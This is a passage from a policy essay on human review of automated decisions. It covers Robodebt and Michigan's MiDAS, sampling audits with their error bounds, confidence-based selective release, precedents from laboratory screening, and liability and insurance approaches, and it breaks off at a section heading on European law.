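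The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) linked the scheme's debts to the suicides of two young men. It also identified removing staff from the process as one of the main causes of the harm, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*.

Yet the rule itself was wrong, even more clearly than in Michigan. An official who checked only that the software had divided by 26 correctly would have approved all of these debts. To stop them, she would have had to insist on payslips or bank records.

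That requirement would probably have stopped the scheme from growing as it did. The department wanted to raise as many cases in a week as it had usually raised in a year. It would have needed about 50 times the staff for a person to examine each case as thoroughly as before. The cost of mandatory review would therefore have limited the harm, even if no reviewer had noticed that averaging was unlawful.

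Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the department kept averaging everyone else's income. Carney argues that Australia has since restored good routes for correcting individual errors but has neglected harm that affects a whole class of people.

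The Royal Commission recommended both review of individual decisions and checks on whole systems. It called for a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, published rules that outside experts could scrutinise, and a body with the power to audit automated systems. It also wanted the department to tell senior officials about important tribunal rulings. None of its 57 recommendations would require a person to approve every automated decision.

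### Reasons, dignity and appeal

Even an accurate system can leave people without an explanation. MiDAS sent demands that gave no factual basis for the accusation. Gilman writes that tax authorities in the Netherlands used an algorithm to help identify childcare benefit fraud, and that parents had to prove their innocence without being able to find out what they had supposedly done wrong. Without reasons, a person cannot tell whether to accept a decision or how to challenge it.

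A human reviewer can give reasons for a decision, but Crootof and colleagues warn that a reviewer who doesn't understand how the system reached its result can only rationalise it after the fact. A law that relies on reviewers to explain decisions must therefore also require systems that they can understand.

The argument from dignity has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, letting a machine make an important decision about someone treats that person as an object, while a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave sees a concern of this kind behind European limits on automated decisions, which he connects with the fear that people's "data shadows" will come to matter more than the people themselves. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky calls this view "neo-Luddite" and "anachronistic". In the weak form, the reviewer shows respect by what she does,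 such as listening to the person's account and being willing to change her mind.

The strong form of the argument would justify review even if it made decisions worse, which is hard to defend to a patient who loses a drug she needs because a reviewer made a mistake. The weak form is more persuasive, but it also requires more of reviewers, because signing a decision without reading or listening doesn't show respect to the person affected.

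Crootof and colleagues cite an empirical study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, in which people saw a decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. This fits the argument that human involvement makes decisions more acceptable. But perceived legitimacy depended far more on whether the data had been gathered for that particular decision or compiled by a third party. An agency that wants people to accept its decisions might therefore gain more by changing where it gets its data than by adding a reviewer.

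The study also measured how legitimate decisions seemed, which is different from how good they were. A reviewer may make a wrong decision look more trustworthy without correcting it. This could do harm if people who believe an official has examined their case are less likely to challenge the result.

The Michigan figures suggest that a right to appeal is not an adequate substitute for routine human review, even if it gives people access to a human at much lower cost. Appeals settled 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7 percent of the total. Of the cases that nobody appealed, 70 percent were wrong. Most people in these cases learned of the accusation only after the 30-day limit for appeals had passed. When people phoned for help, the agency left more than 90 percent of calls unanswered.

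The agency could have avoided part of that failure by writing to people at their current addresses, giving its reasons and answering the phone. Many more of them would then have appealed. Human review before a decision takes effect is most valuable where people are unlikely to appeal however good the appeals process is, for example because they are ill, afraid of the authorities or unaware that anything has gone wrong. A patient whose prescription the AI has wrongly renewed is similarly unlikely to appeal.

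### Nine roles for a human in the loop

Correcting errors, giving reasons and taking responsibility are different roles. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that lawmakers might want a human in the loop to play, some more admirable than others. The table lists these roles and what each would require.

| Role | What the person is there to do | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, adjust for individual circumstances, counter bias | Information the system lacks and time to use it |
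| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | Regular practice and a working off switch |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | An understanding of how the system reached it |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as a person | Some contact with that person |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | The power to change it |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | Nothing beyond being there |
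| Friction | Slow the process down | A limit on cases per hour |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human in a job | A job |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system | Skill with people and with the software |

One person can play several roles at once and may succeed in one while failing in another. A physician who approves 60 prescription renewals an hour probably catches few errors and hardly slows the system down, but she still serves well as a stand-in. If a statute requires only that a human be involved, a company can comply by filling whichever role is cheapest.

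Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to say what the human reviewer is for. Until they do, nobody can judge whether a review requirement works. If the purpose is to correct errors, a regulator can measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. If the purpose is to give reasons, the regulator can ask reviewers to explain a sample of decisions and compare their explanations with the evidence in the file. The regulator would need to run each test separately, because reviewers' results on one can't be inferred from their results on the other.

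Stating the purpose of human review in law also exposes self-interested arguments for it. Crootof and colleagues find it "entirely predictable" that an association of physicians would favour software that assists physicians. The association may still be right about safety, but if the law named error correction as its aim, the association would have to show that physicians catch errors.

Vague requirements may do harm as well as waste money. The scholar Ben Green, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, argues that rules requiring human oversight often lend legitimacy to faulty government algorithms without fixing them. On this view, Michigan could have kept the averaging rule, had an official sign every MiDAS finding, and faced less criticism.

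### Who answers for the decision

Supporters of review worry that officials and companies will blame the algorithm for unpopular or harmful decisions. If a named person must approve each decision, that person has a reason to take care, and anyone harmed knows whom to approach first. The World Economic Forum's article describes a bank manager in Kuala Lumpur whom regulators hold responsible for her bank's lending model. She questions its outputs and makes sure mistakes are corrected.

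The researcher M. C. Elish calls one serious problem with this arrangement the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they could not have prevented, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or installed it.

Crootof and colleagues illustrate the tendency with a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors on the destroyer USS John S. McCain. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer steering between stations without realising it. The notice showing which station had control was so small that neither helmsman saw it was the wrong station. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and committed nearly half a billion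 dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its other destroyers. Reporters who investigated the accident found no consequences for anyone who had developed or deployed the technology.

The same could happen to a physician who approves AI prescriptions. Her employer decides how many cases she reviews and the software company decides what appears on her screen, but her name is on the approval, so she is the obvious person to sue if a patient dies.

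Supporters of human review can reply that responsibility should follow control. Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer can fairly be held responsible for a decision if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make it. A law can spell out those conditions and leave the organisations liable for whatever was outside her control. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also links responsibility to control. It finds that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and says that responsibility should rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

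Removing the reviewer does not ensure that blame reaches the people in charge, either. In most of the Michigan cases that the state later reviewed, the computer had made the finding alone, so there was no investigator to blame. Even so, a federal appeals court ruled that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*). Two of the contractors in the same lawsuit settled for a total of $180,000. The moral crumple zone is therefore a strong objection to laws that hold only the reviewer responsible for a decision, but a weaker one to laws that also hold the provider and deployer responsible.

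### What reviewers would need to be like

These arguments hold only if reviewers can change the result, and some people who take part in automated decisions cannot. In Australia's aged-care system, assessors interview a person and enter the answers into a program, which calculates a level of support that the assessors cannot override (The New Daily, 2026). The program depends on their input, so they are in the loop in Baum and Laux's sense, but they do not carry out human review.

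Reviewers must also use their own judgement. Michigan gave fraud decisions back to its staff in August 2015, and the agency said staff would contact claimants or employers where necessary. The claimants who later sued alleged that these officials used no more discretion than the computer had. A lawyer for unemployed people in another case told Metro Times that many of the "abusive standards" had survived and that people were now applying them. These claims come from one side in a dispute, but they describe what would happen if an agency added reviewers and kept the rule.

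Human review helps only if someone acts on the problems it finds. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* notes that many people recognised the scheme's flaws but did not challenge its results, and suggests that discomfort with uncertainty was likely one of many factors. Pressure from above was another. In a passage reproduced in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), Holmes describes how far public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". In Michigan, claimants alleged that state officials took judges off fraud appeals after the judges raised concerns. Reviewers therefore need protection when they disagree, and their disagreements have to reach someone who can change the rule, or they will at best correct the same mistake one case at a time.

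Finally, reviewers must be able to catch errors even when they are rare. Michigan's automated findings were wrong so often that an official who phoned ten of the accused would probably have discovered the problem in a morning. Errors are much harder to find when a system makes one in every 500 cases. The two scandals show how much harm a bad system can do without human review, but they provide little evidence that reviewers can find the occasional mistakes of a good one.

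## The case for statistical checks instead of review of every decision

Supporters of statistical checks would limit a system's overall error rate and have experts review random samples and the cases in which the system is least certain. In Michigan, for example, an auditor could have drawn a random sample of 20 fraud findings that the state's computer had made alone and asked employers for week-by-week wages. She could have expected about 17 to be wrong, which would have been enough evidence to stop the system without opening the other 40,000 files.

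Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, defend a version of this position by comparing AI systems with surgeons. Hospitals and licensing bodies let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains work, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results and the power to withdraw a licence. Konrad and colleagues would authorise AI on similar terms, for one specific use at a time, on evidence that outsiders can check. Someone would have to monitor the system after release, answer for its results, hear appeals and withdraw it if it fell below a standard set in advance. Konrad and colleagues argue mainly against requiring developers to explain a model's inner workings first, but their argument also applies to requiring a person to approve every output. Where nobody has a good way to check the outputs, they would allow the AI only to assist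 a named person.

Checking a sample gives reviewers more time for each case. At two minutes a case, a physician needs about 330 hours to read 10,000 prescription renewals. In half that time, she could spend 20 minutes on each of 500 renewals, and call the patient or look up a missing kidney test where necessary. If she finds a fault in the software, the company can correct it for every later patient.

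*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents an economic model that supports testing AI systems on a limited group of users before general release. The regulator either permits release or requires such a trial, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. In the model, this policy produces the best outcome for society, but taxes on harm do not, because developers may be more optimistic about the risks than everyone else and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. The model deals with harms to society at large, such as fraud and political polarisation, so it is of little help in deciding how many prescription renewals to audit.

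### What a clean sample shows

If a system errs in a fraction p of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1 percent, a sample of 299 cases contains no errors slightly less than 5 percent of the time. An auditor who finds no errors in such a sample can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. The 95 percent describes the test's reliability. A regulator that applied the test once to each of many systems with error rates of 1 percent or more would, on average, wrongly pass fewer than one in 20 of them.

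When the error rate p is small, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases, (1 − p)ⁿ, is close to e^(−pn), which equals 0.05 when pn is about 3. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on the error rate after n error-free cases is therefore about 3/n, or 1 percent after 300 cases and 0.1 percent after 3,000. Showing with the same confidence that the error rate is below one in a million would take about three million error-free cases, which few systems can accumulate before release.

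The bound on the error rate depends on the number of cases in the sample and hardly at all on their share of the total. The monthly review of 5 to 10 percent of renewals in the Doctronic agreement could therefore be strict or lax, depending on how many patients use the service. Ten percent of 200 renewals is 20 cases, which, if all are clean, are still compatible with an error rate as high as about 14 percent. Ten percent of 100,000 renewals is 10,000 cases, which, if all are clean, show a rate below 0.03 percent. A regulator would do better to specify the bound it wants and calculate the sample size from that.

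The calculation also assumes that the auditors judge every case correctly. If they notice only 60 percent of the errors in the cases they read, the true error rate could be nearly 1.7 percent even when they find no errors in a sample of 299. Auditors should miss fewer errors than reviewers because they can take more time and consult records that the system didn't use. But they would still miss an error if they made the same mistake as the system, as Michigan's investigators did when they applied the averaging rule themselves.

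### Errors, repeated tests and subgroups

Requiring a sample with no errors can fail good systems. A system that errs in 0.5 percent of cases, half the limit, gets through 299 cases without an error only 22 percent of the time. A larger sample can allow a few errors. The table gives the sample size needed for 95 percent confidence that the true error rate is below the limit.

| Errors found | Cases needed for a 1% limit | Cases needed for a 0.1% limit |
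|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,049 | about 10,500 |

The auditor has to choose a row before she starts. If she plans for 299 cases, finds an error and extends the sample to 473, then to 628 after a second error, she gives a bad system several chances to pass. A company that may resubmit its system every month has the same advantage. A system exactly at the 1 percent limit has about a 5 percent chance of passing any one test, but a 46 percent chance of passing at least one of 12. The regulator can divide the permitted 5 percent among the 12 tests, which raises the error-free sample required each month from 299 cases to 546. Other statistical methods let an auditor check the result after every case, but they give a wider bound.

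Checking the error rate for each subgroup requires a much larger sample. A random sample of 300 patients includes about six from a group that makes up 2 percent of the total. Even if the system handles all six correctly, its error rate for that group could be as high as 39 percent. To show a rate below 1 percent in each of ten groups, an auditor needs at least 299 cases from each group, or 2,990 in all.

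If the regulator requires all ten groups to pass, each test can stay at 95 percent confidence, because a system that is unsafe for one group can be approved only if it passes that group's test. But good systems will often fail. A system with an error rate of 0.1 percent in every group, a tenth of the limit, has only a 5 percent chance of handling all 2,990 cases without an error. Its provider would need larger samples that allow some errors. If the regulator instead lets the system act alone in each group where it passes, the regulator is more likely to approve an unsafe use. If the error rate is exactly at the limit in all ten groups, the regulator has about a 40 percent chance of wrongly approving at least one, unless it makes each test stricter.

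### What a sampled audit misses

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions in a month and gets 10 of them wrong. An audit of a random 10 percent finds one error on average. It misses all ten about 35 percent of the time, since each error has a 90 percent chance of being left out of the sample and 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. If an audit finds no errors, there could still be as many as 28 in that month's decisions, at 95 percent confidence.

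The audit also doesn't correct errors by itself. Of the ten patients, the auditor can phone only the one whose case she read. If reviewers had read every case before release and caught 60 percent of the errors, they would have protected six of the ten.

Audits can make up some of this difference by improving the system. If the one error leads the company to find and fix a fault that causes half of all the errors, five fewer patients a month receive a wrong decision from then on. Reviewers with a 60 percent catch rate protect six a month, but they have to read ten times as many cases to do it. The comparison favours audits when errors share a few causes and someone acts on the findings, and review when errors have little in common or a single one can be fatal.

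Someone also has to carry out the audits. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 692 AI medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The review found that the documents for only 62 of them included plans to study the device's performance after release. Companies and regulators could neglect statistical checks as easily as human reviewers can neglect individual cases.

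### Releasing only the confident cases

If experts review a random sample of decisions, most of their time goes to easy cases that the system got right. *Selective release* uses their time better by letting the system act alone when its confidence is high and passing the remaining cases to people. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, trace the idea to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on machines that read printed characters. In their version, a small language model answers first, a larger one takes over if the small one's confidence is low, and a human expert decides if too much uncertainty remains.

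A confidence score is useful only if it matches the chance that the answer is right. Fanconi and van der Schaar adjust their scores using 100 questions with known answers. That may be enough to make the scores more realistic, but even 100 cases without an error would show only that the error rate is below about 3 percent. Their method also weighs errors against computation and the burden on experts, so it doesn't set a maximum error rate.

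Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, do set a ceiling. Their method has five steps:

1. One AI model answers a task and a second model scores the answer from 0 to 1. If the score falls below a threshold, the first model revises its answer and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
2. The organisation lists the release rules it is willing to consider, each of which combines a threshold with a maximum number of attempts.
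3. It runs the system on pilot tasks, and experts mark the answers that reach the threshold as right or wrong. These marked answers form the *calibration set*.
4. For each rule, the organisation calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the rule's true error rate were at the limit. It approves the rule only if that probability is very small.
5. From the approved rules, it adopts the one that releases the most answers. Experts handle every task on which the AI's answer falls short, and they handle all tasks if no rule qualifies.

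Step 4 uses the same arithmetic as a sampled audit, with a correction for testing many rules at once. Cho and Sun allowed errors in up to 5 percent of released answers and asked for 90 percent confidence. A single rule would meet that standard after 45 answers without errors. They compared 30 rules, and under their correction a rule that allows the full ten attempts needs 88 answers without errors to be sure of approval.

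One test of the method used questions about company financial reports, such as how fast a division's service sales grew in the year when its product sales peaked. The first model answered 54 percent correctly on the first attempt and 89 percent by the tenth, short of the required 95 percent. Relying on the second model's scores alone did not solve the problem. When the system released answers that had scored at least 0.95 five times in a row, it handled 77 percent of questions but got 5.7 percent of those wrong. When it required a perfect score three times in a row, it handled only 1.3 percent of questions.

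Cho and Sun's method released an average of 2.50 percent of answers with 1,000 expert labels and 24.17 percent with 5,000. In both cases, about 1.20 percent of the released answers were wrong. The average rose without any change to the AI because the extra labels made it possible to approve a rule that was already safe. With 1,000 labels, there was too little evidence to release any answers in 27 of 30 runs. With 5,000, the method chose the same rule in 29 of 30 runs, which required one perfect score within ten attempts.

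The error figure is less precise than it looks. That rule released answers to 250 of the 1,000 questions set aside for the final test, and three were wrong. By the usual calculation, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 percent, which is still within the limit.

Labelling takes a lot of expert time. If labelling an answer takes as long as an ordinary review, an organisation that labels 5,000 answers and then releases 24 percent of its tasks without review must process about 20,700 more tasks before it saves any expert time overall. Labelling adds much less work if the answers come from cases that experts had to review anyway, as they do in the first phase of a staged release.

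The number of labels needed also rises steeply as a system's error rate approaches the limit. In Cho and Sun's simulations, the organisation needed 600 labels when the true error rate was five percentage points below the limit and 16,300 when it was one point below. They prove that even the best method needs roughly four times as many labels when the margin is halved. Running the AI more often doesn't help, because only an expert can judge whether an answer was right. A better model therefore saves expert time both because it can take on more cases and because it needs fewer labels to prove that it is safe.

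Cho and Sun's guarantee depends on three assumptions. Both models and the release rule must stay the same after calibration, so an update to either model can make the old labels useless. The pilot tasks must be independent of one another and come from the same population as later tasks, which is no longer true if a clinic starts to treat older patients. The expert's verdicts must also be correct. In the financial test, the verdicts came from the benchmark's published answers, corrected grading software and a researcher's checks, and Cho and Sun dropped 377 questions whose answers they could not settle. Practising experts who must label every case, including the ambiguous ones, would probably disagree more often.

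Every error also counts equally under the guarantee, so a misplaced decimal in a footnote uses up as much of the 5 percent as a wrong profit figure. For high-risk decisions, a regulator would need a separate limit for each level of severity, with its own sample.

### Cervical smears

US laboratories have used sampling and selective release for decades, starting with human readers. In cervical screening, a cytotechnologist examines a slide of cells for signs of cancer or its precursors. Under federal rules (eCFR, section 493.1274), a senior specialist must confirm every slide the cytotechnologist marks abnormal. The laboratory must also recheck at least 10 percent of the cases marked negative, chosen at random and including women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer.

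The law therefore lets a laboratory report up to 90 percent of negative cases after a single reading. A random 10 percent recheck will find at most about a tenth of the abnormalities that the first reader missed. But unlike an ordinary audit, the recheck happens before the laboratory reports the result, so patients whose missed abnormalities it finds still benefit.

Other parts of the regulation compensate for the small sample. When a woman has a serious abnormality, the laboratory must look again at any normal slides of hers that it still has from the previous five years. Each year it must count how often rechecks changed a negative result to an abnormal one. It must also compare each reader's record with the laboratory's overall figures. According to CAP Today, an accreditation checklist now directs some of the rechecks to smears that followed a positive test for human papillomavirus, the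 main cause of cervical cancer.

The regulation also protects the quality of the first reading. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and that many must be spread over at least eight hours, or just under five minutes a slide. The laboratory must set a limit for each reader based on their performance and reassess it at least every six months. The Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, has proposed a state maximum of 80 cervical slides, or six minutes each. A law on AI review could cap workloads in the same way. This would give reviewers time to examine each decision, and rechecks would show whether they were using that time well.

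In 1998, the FDA approved a machine, the AutoPap system, for initial screening of slides. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2009) describes how it works under its later name, FocalPoint. The machine scores each slide by how likely it is to contain abnormal cells. The laboratory may report the lowest-scoring slides, up to 25 percent of the total, as negative without human review. People read the rest. Under the approval wording, which PubAnnotation reproduces, the machine also selects at least 15 percent of slides for a second manual review.

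The FDA approved AutoPap for primary Pap smear screening after a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. The system produced fewer false negatives and fewer false positives than the usual practice, according to Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*.

A later randomised trial in Greater Manchester gives a more mixed picture. *MAVARIC*, by Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, compared manual reading of slides with machine-assisted reading. Machine-assisted reading was 60 to 80 percent more productive but detected 8 percent fewer moderate or severe precancerous changes and cancers, and the researchers advised against introducing it. However, they also found that letting the FocalPoint machine clear some slides with no human reading would have missed less than 1 percent of such cases in routine screening. The loss of accuracy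 therefore appeared in the combined work of people and machines, not in the slides the machine could have cleared alone. Requiring a person to look at every slide would have given up the time saved on those slides without correcting that loss.

The precedent has limits. The FDA has not allowed every machine to clear slides alone. According to the FDA's documents on the ThinPrep Integrated Imager, a person must examine the selected areas of every slide. Cervical precancer also usually develops slowly, so the next screening may catch what the last one missed, but a wrong dose of a blood thinner may seriously harm or kill a patient before anyone catches the error.

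Laboratories must also keep people who can read slides without the machine. The FDA's *Class 3 Device Recall BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler* (2018) reports that when FocalPoint instruments failed to start in cold rooms, the manufacturer said no erroneous results could go out because staff would screen the slides by hand. That fallback works only while laboratories have enough trained readers.

### Blood tests

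Many hospital laboratories let software release routine blood results, a practice called *autoverification*. If an analyser measures a patient's potassium at 4.1 millimoles per litre, the software confirms that the instrument raised no warning, that the value is within a set range and that it is close to the patient's previous result, then sends it to her doctor. If the value is 7.2, the software holds it for a technologist, who may find that red cells burst in the tube and leaked potassium into the sample, or that the patient needs urgent treatment.

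This is selective release based on fixed rules instead of a confidence score. The federal regulations require laboratories to have a system for spotting results that look inconsistent with information such as the patient's age, sex, diagnosis or other test values. Software can apply such criteria to every result, while a tired technologist might skip some.

Laboratories regularly run control samples with a known concentration through the analyser, a safeguard that most AI systems lack. If a control gives the wrong value, the regulations require the laboratory to evaluate every patient result from the failed run and all results since the last good run. The laboratory therefore searches for the patients a faulty analyser may have affected, whereas a sampled audit leaves most of them undiscovered.

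An AI provider could do something similar by running a fixed set of cases with known answers through its system every day. If the answers changed after a software update, the provider could recheck the decisions made since the last good run. This would work less well than in a laboratory, because potassium behaves in much the same way in every tube, but an AI system can answer every control case correctly and still fail with a kind of patient missing from the set.

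### When an average hides the harm

The main objection to an error limit is that a system can stay within it while failing one group of people badly. Robodebt's income averaging worked for people who earned the same amount every fortnight, but it failed those with irregular work. An overall error rate would have combined the results for both groups.

Suppose a renewal system gets 40 of 10,000 decisions wrong, a rate of 0.4 percent, and 32 of those errors affect the 200 patients with advanced kidney disease. The error rate is 16 percent for those patients and about 0.08 percent for everyone else. An audit of 1,000 random cases would find about four errors. The system would pass, because auditors could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the overall error rate is below 1 percent.

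An auditor who reads those four cases closely may notice that three involve patients with damaged kidneys. That is a good reason to require a description of each error as well as a count. But spotting this pattern depends on luck, because the sample includes only about 20 such patients. A regulator that already suspects a problem with a group should have the provider test that group separately, and can forbid autonomous outputs for those patients until the system passes.

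Konrad and colleagues apply a similar principle to whole oversight arrangements. They would judge each arrangement by its weakest part, so a high score for testing could not make up for having no monitoring or no way to appeal. A regulator can likewise judge an AI system by its worst result across groups of patients.

Some groups are too small to test separately. A hospital that sees 60 patients a year with a rare disorder would take five years to collect 299 cases, and the provider would probably have replaced the model by then. Human review is the sensible default for these patients, and the savings on common cases can help pay for it. Reviewers would then see mostly unusual cases, where their knowledge is most likely to help.

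Auditors can't test a group that nobody has thought to define. The harm may fall on people who share a combination of traits, such as taking two drugs and having had a recent operation, and the provider may not record the trait that matters. Random samples help somewhat because auditors don't have to guess where the errors are, but they rarely include enough people with the same combination to reveal a pattern. Since patients rarely notice a wrongful approval, auditors would also have to follow up with some patients whose drugs were approved months later to check whether the drugs had harmed them.

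## The case for relying on liability and insurance

Review mandates and statistical checks both leave the regulator to decide how a company should look for errors. Supporters of liability would instead make whoever controls the risk pay for injuries, and let them choose between physician review, audits and better software. A company could then change its method as the software improves, without waiting for a rule change.

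### Negligence and strict liability

Under *negligence*, an injured person wins compensation only if the defendant took too little care. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 US case about whether a barge owner had to keep an attendant aboard. The barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is required when its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. He found that this owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, but he did not hold that every barge always needs an attendant.

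The break-even rule makes the same comparison for human review. In the earlier example, when the AI erred in 2 percent of cases, review prevented $60 of harm per case and cost $29.80, so a company that skipped it would be negligent. If the AI erred in 0.2 percent of cases and the loss per error were the same, skipping review would not be negligent.

Under *strict liability*, the defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The company, rather than the court, therefore has to work out how much checking is reasonable. Without review, the system that errs in 2 percent of cases causes an average of $100 of harm per case. With review, the company pays $29.80 per case for the review and its false overrides, plus $40 for the errors that reviewers miss. It chooses review because the total of $69.80 is less than $100.

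Strict liability and negligence can lead a company to different choices when a better method appears. Suppose a new software check costs $5 a case and cuts the error rate to 0.5 percent, so that harm and checking together cost $30 a case without human review. A strictly liable company would switch and save $39.80 a case. Under negligence, a well-informed court would accept the switch, because human review would now prevent only $15 of harm a case and cost $29.80. But a court that relied on customary practice might still find the company negligent for skipping review. The company would then pay $30 a case with the new method and $29.80 with the old one, because it owes nothing for errors that reviewers miss, so it would keep the old method even though it is worse overall.

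Strict liability also affects how widely a company offers its service. A careful company that is liable only for negligence pays nothing for the $40 of harm that remains in each case, so it may serve patients for whom the service does more harm than good.

Insurance spreads the cost of rare injuries, but it can weaken the incentive to prevent them because the insurer pays. Insurers respond by charging careless customers more or refusing to cover them, which requires evidence about the AI system. If each error costs $5,000, an insurer that has seen 300 error-free cases can't rule out average losses of $50 a case. With 3,000 error-free cases, that figure falls to $5. Companies may therefore run statistical checks to get a lower premium, even if no regulator requires them.

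### When liability fails

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared making people pay for harm afterwards with setting safety rules in advance. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do. It also tends to cost less to administer, because courts act only after an injury, while regulators must also supervise companies that never hurt anyone. Safety rules work better when companies can't pay for all the harm they might cause, or when injured people are unlikely to sue. Shavell concluded that combining the two is often best.

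A company that cannot pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a firm with $5 million in assets runs a system that has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the firm can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $5,000. It won't spend $100,000 a year on audits that would remove the risk, and it won't buy full insurance voluntarily. If the law required $500 million of cover, the premium would be at least $500,000, and a large enough discount for audits would make them worth buying. Requiring only $50 million of cover would not be enough, because expected claims would be about $50,000 a year, less than the audits cost.

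Injured people may also be unable to prove what caused their injury. Suppose 100 of a service's patients would have developed kidney failure anyway, and its software's faulty renewals cause another 40 cases. The chance that the software caused any one patient's illness is then about 29 percent. Civil courts usually require proof that the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the injury, so all 140 patients would lose if statistics were the only evidence. If the faulty renewals had caused 120 cases instead, the chance would be about 55 percent, and the company might have to compensate all 220 patients, including the 100 it did not harm. Records of the information the system had when it approved each renewal could help courts identify which patients it harmed.

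Small losses rarely lead to lawsuits, even when they add up to a large total. If a billing system overcharges 50,000 people by $40 each, they lose $2 million in total, but nobody will spend thousands of dollars to recover $40. A class action can combine the claims, as it did for the victims of Robodebt, but only if people discover the loss and their contracts don't force them to bring claims individually.

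### Whether competition makes up for it

Companies might still check their systems to keep their customers. In *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025) model competing firms that buy answers from large AI models and resell them. Each firm can verify an answer before passing it on, but customers can't see whether it has. If customers never return, no firm verifies its answers, because verification costs money and customers won't pay more for checks they can't see. Firms then compete only on price and on which AI model they use.

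Repeat business can change this, because in the model a customer who receives a wrong answer leaves for good. A firm therefore verifies an answer if doing so costs no more than the future profit from keeping the customer, multiplied by the reduction in the chance of an error. If verification costs $2 and cuts the error rate from 2 to 0.5 percent, the customer must be worth at least $133 in future profit. If the AI is ten times as reliable and verification cuts errors from 0.2 to 0.05 percent, the customer must be worth at least $1,333. Competition can't drive the price down to cost, because a firm that makes no profit from its customers loses no profit when they leave.

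Firms verify more when errors are costly for a larger share of customers. In a numerical example, once these customers make up about a quarter of the market, firms also switch to a more expensive AI model that errs in 13 percent of cases instead of 20. Iyidogan and Ozkes conclude that firms will verify more in markets such as law and medicine than in others.

That conclusion depends on customers recognising a wrong answer as soon as they receive it. A lawyer whose brief cites an invented case will probably find out within weeks, but the patient whose lisinopril no longer suits her may stay with the service for years and recommend it because it is quick. The model also assumes that the customer suffers the harm. A bank that buys a system for screening loan applications has little reason to change supplier when the system wrongly refuses applicants.

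### Charging the developer or the user

When an injured person can sue, the law must still decide who pays. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model a developer that sells an AI system to a decision-maker, such as a doctor considering a risky treatment. The developer can spend money on making the system more reliable, but buyers can't see whether it has done so. When the system is unreliable, its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The doctor can pay to double-check it, which catches some of the unreliable recommendations. If the treatment does harm, she suffers a loss of her own, which represents her concern for the patient and the damage to her reputation.

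In one illustration, the treatment is worth 4 units to the doctor. In 30 percent of cases, it does 20 units of harm to the patient and the doctor loses 4 units in reputation. A check costs 0.2 units and catches 80 percent of unreliable recommendations.

With these values, if the doctor is liable, she checks favourable recommendations when the system is reliable between about 14 and 89 percent of the time. Below that range she doesn't give the treatment, and above it she follows the recommendation without checking. These choices are the best for society given the system she has. But the developer spends nothing on reliability, because it pays for no injuries and can't charge more for an improvement that buyers can't see.

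If the developer is liable, it invests. But the doctor stops checking, because her expected loss of reputation is at most 1.2 units, well below the 4 she gains from treating. If she had more reputation at stake, she might still check, and she might even avoid a system that would have helped her patients.

The better arrangement therefore depends on how reliable the technology is. In the illustration, holding the doctor liable is better until the system is reliable about 65 percent of the time, which means it gives the right answer in about 83 percent of cases. Above that, holding the developer liable is better. A liable developer would raise reliability from 65 to about 76 percent, enough to make up for the lost checks. The exact figures mean little outside this example, but De Chiara and colleagues prove that developer liability is always better once the technology is good enough.

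They also find that if buyers could see how reliable the system was, holding the doctor liable would give both doctor and developer the right incentives, because the developer could charge more for a better product. Publishing audited error rates could therefore make liability work better. But the model assumes that whoever is liable can pay in full and that every victim is compensated, so it leaves out the failures that most often lead people to ask for regulation.

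### European law and the insurance market

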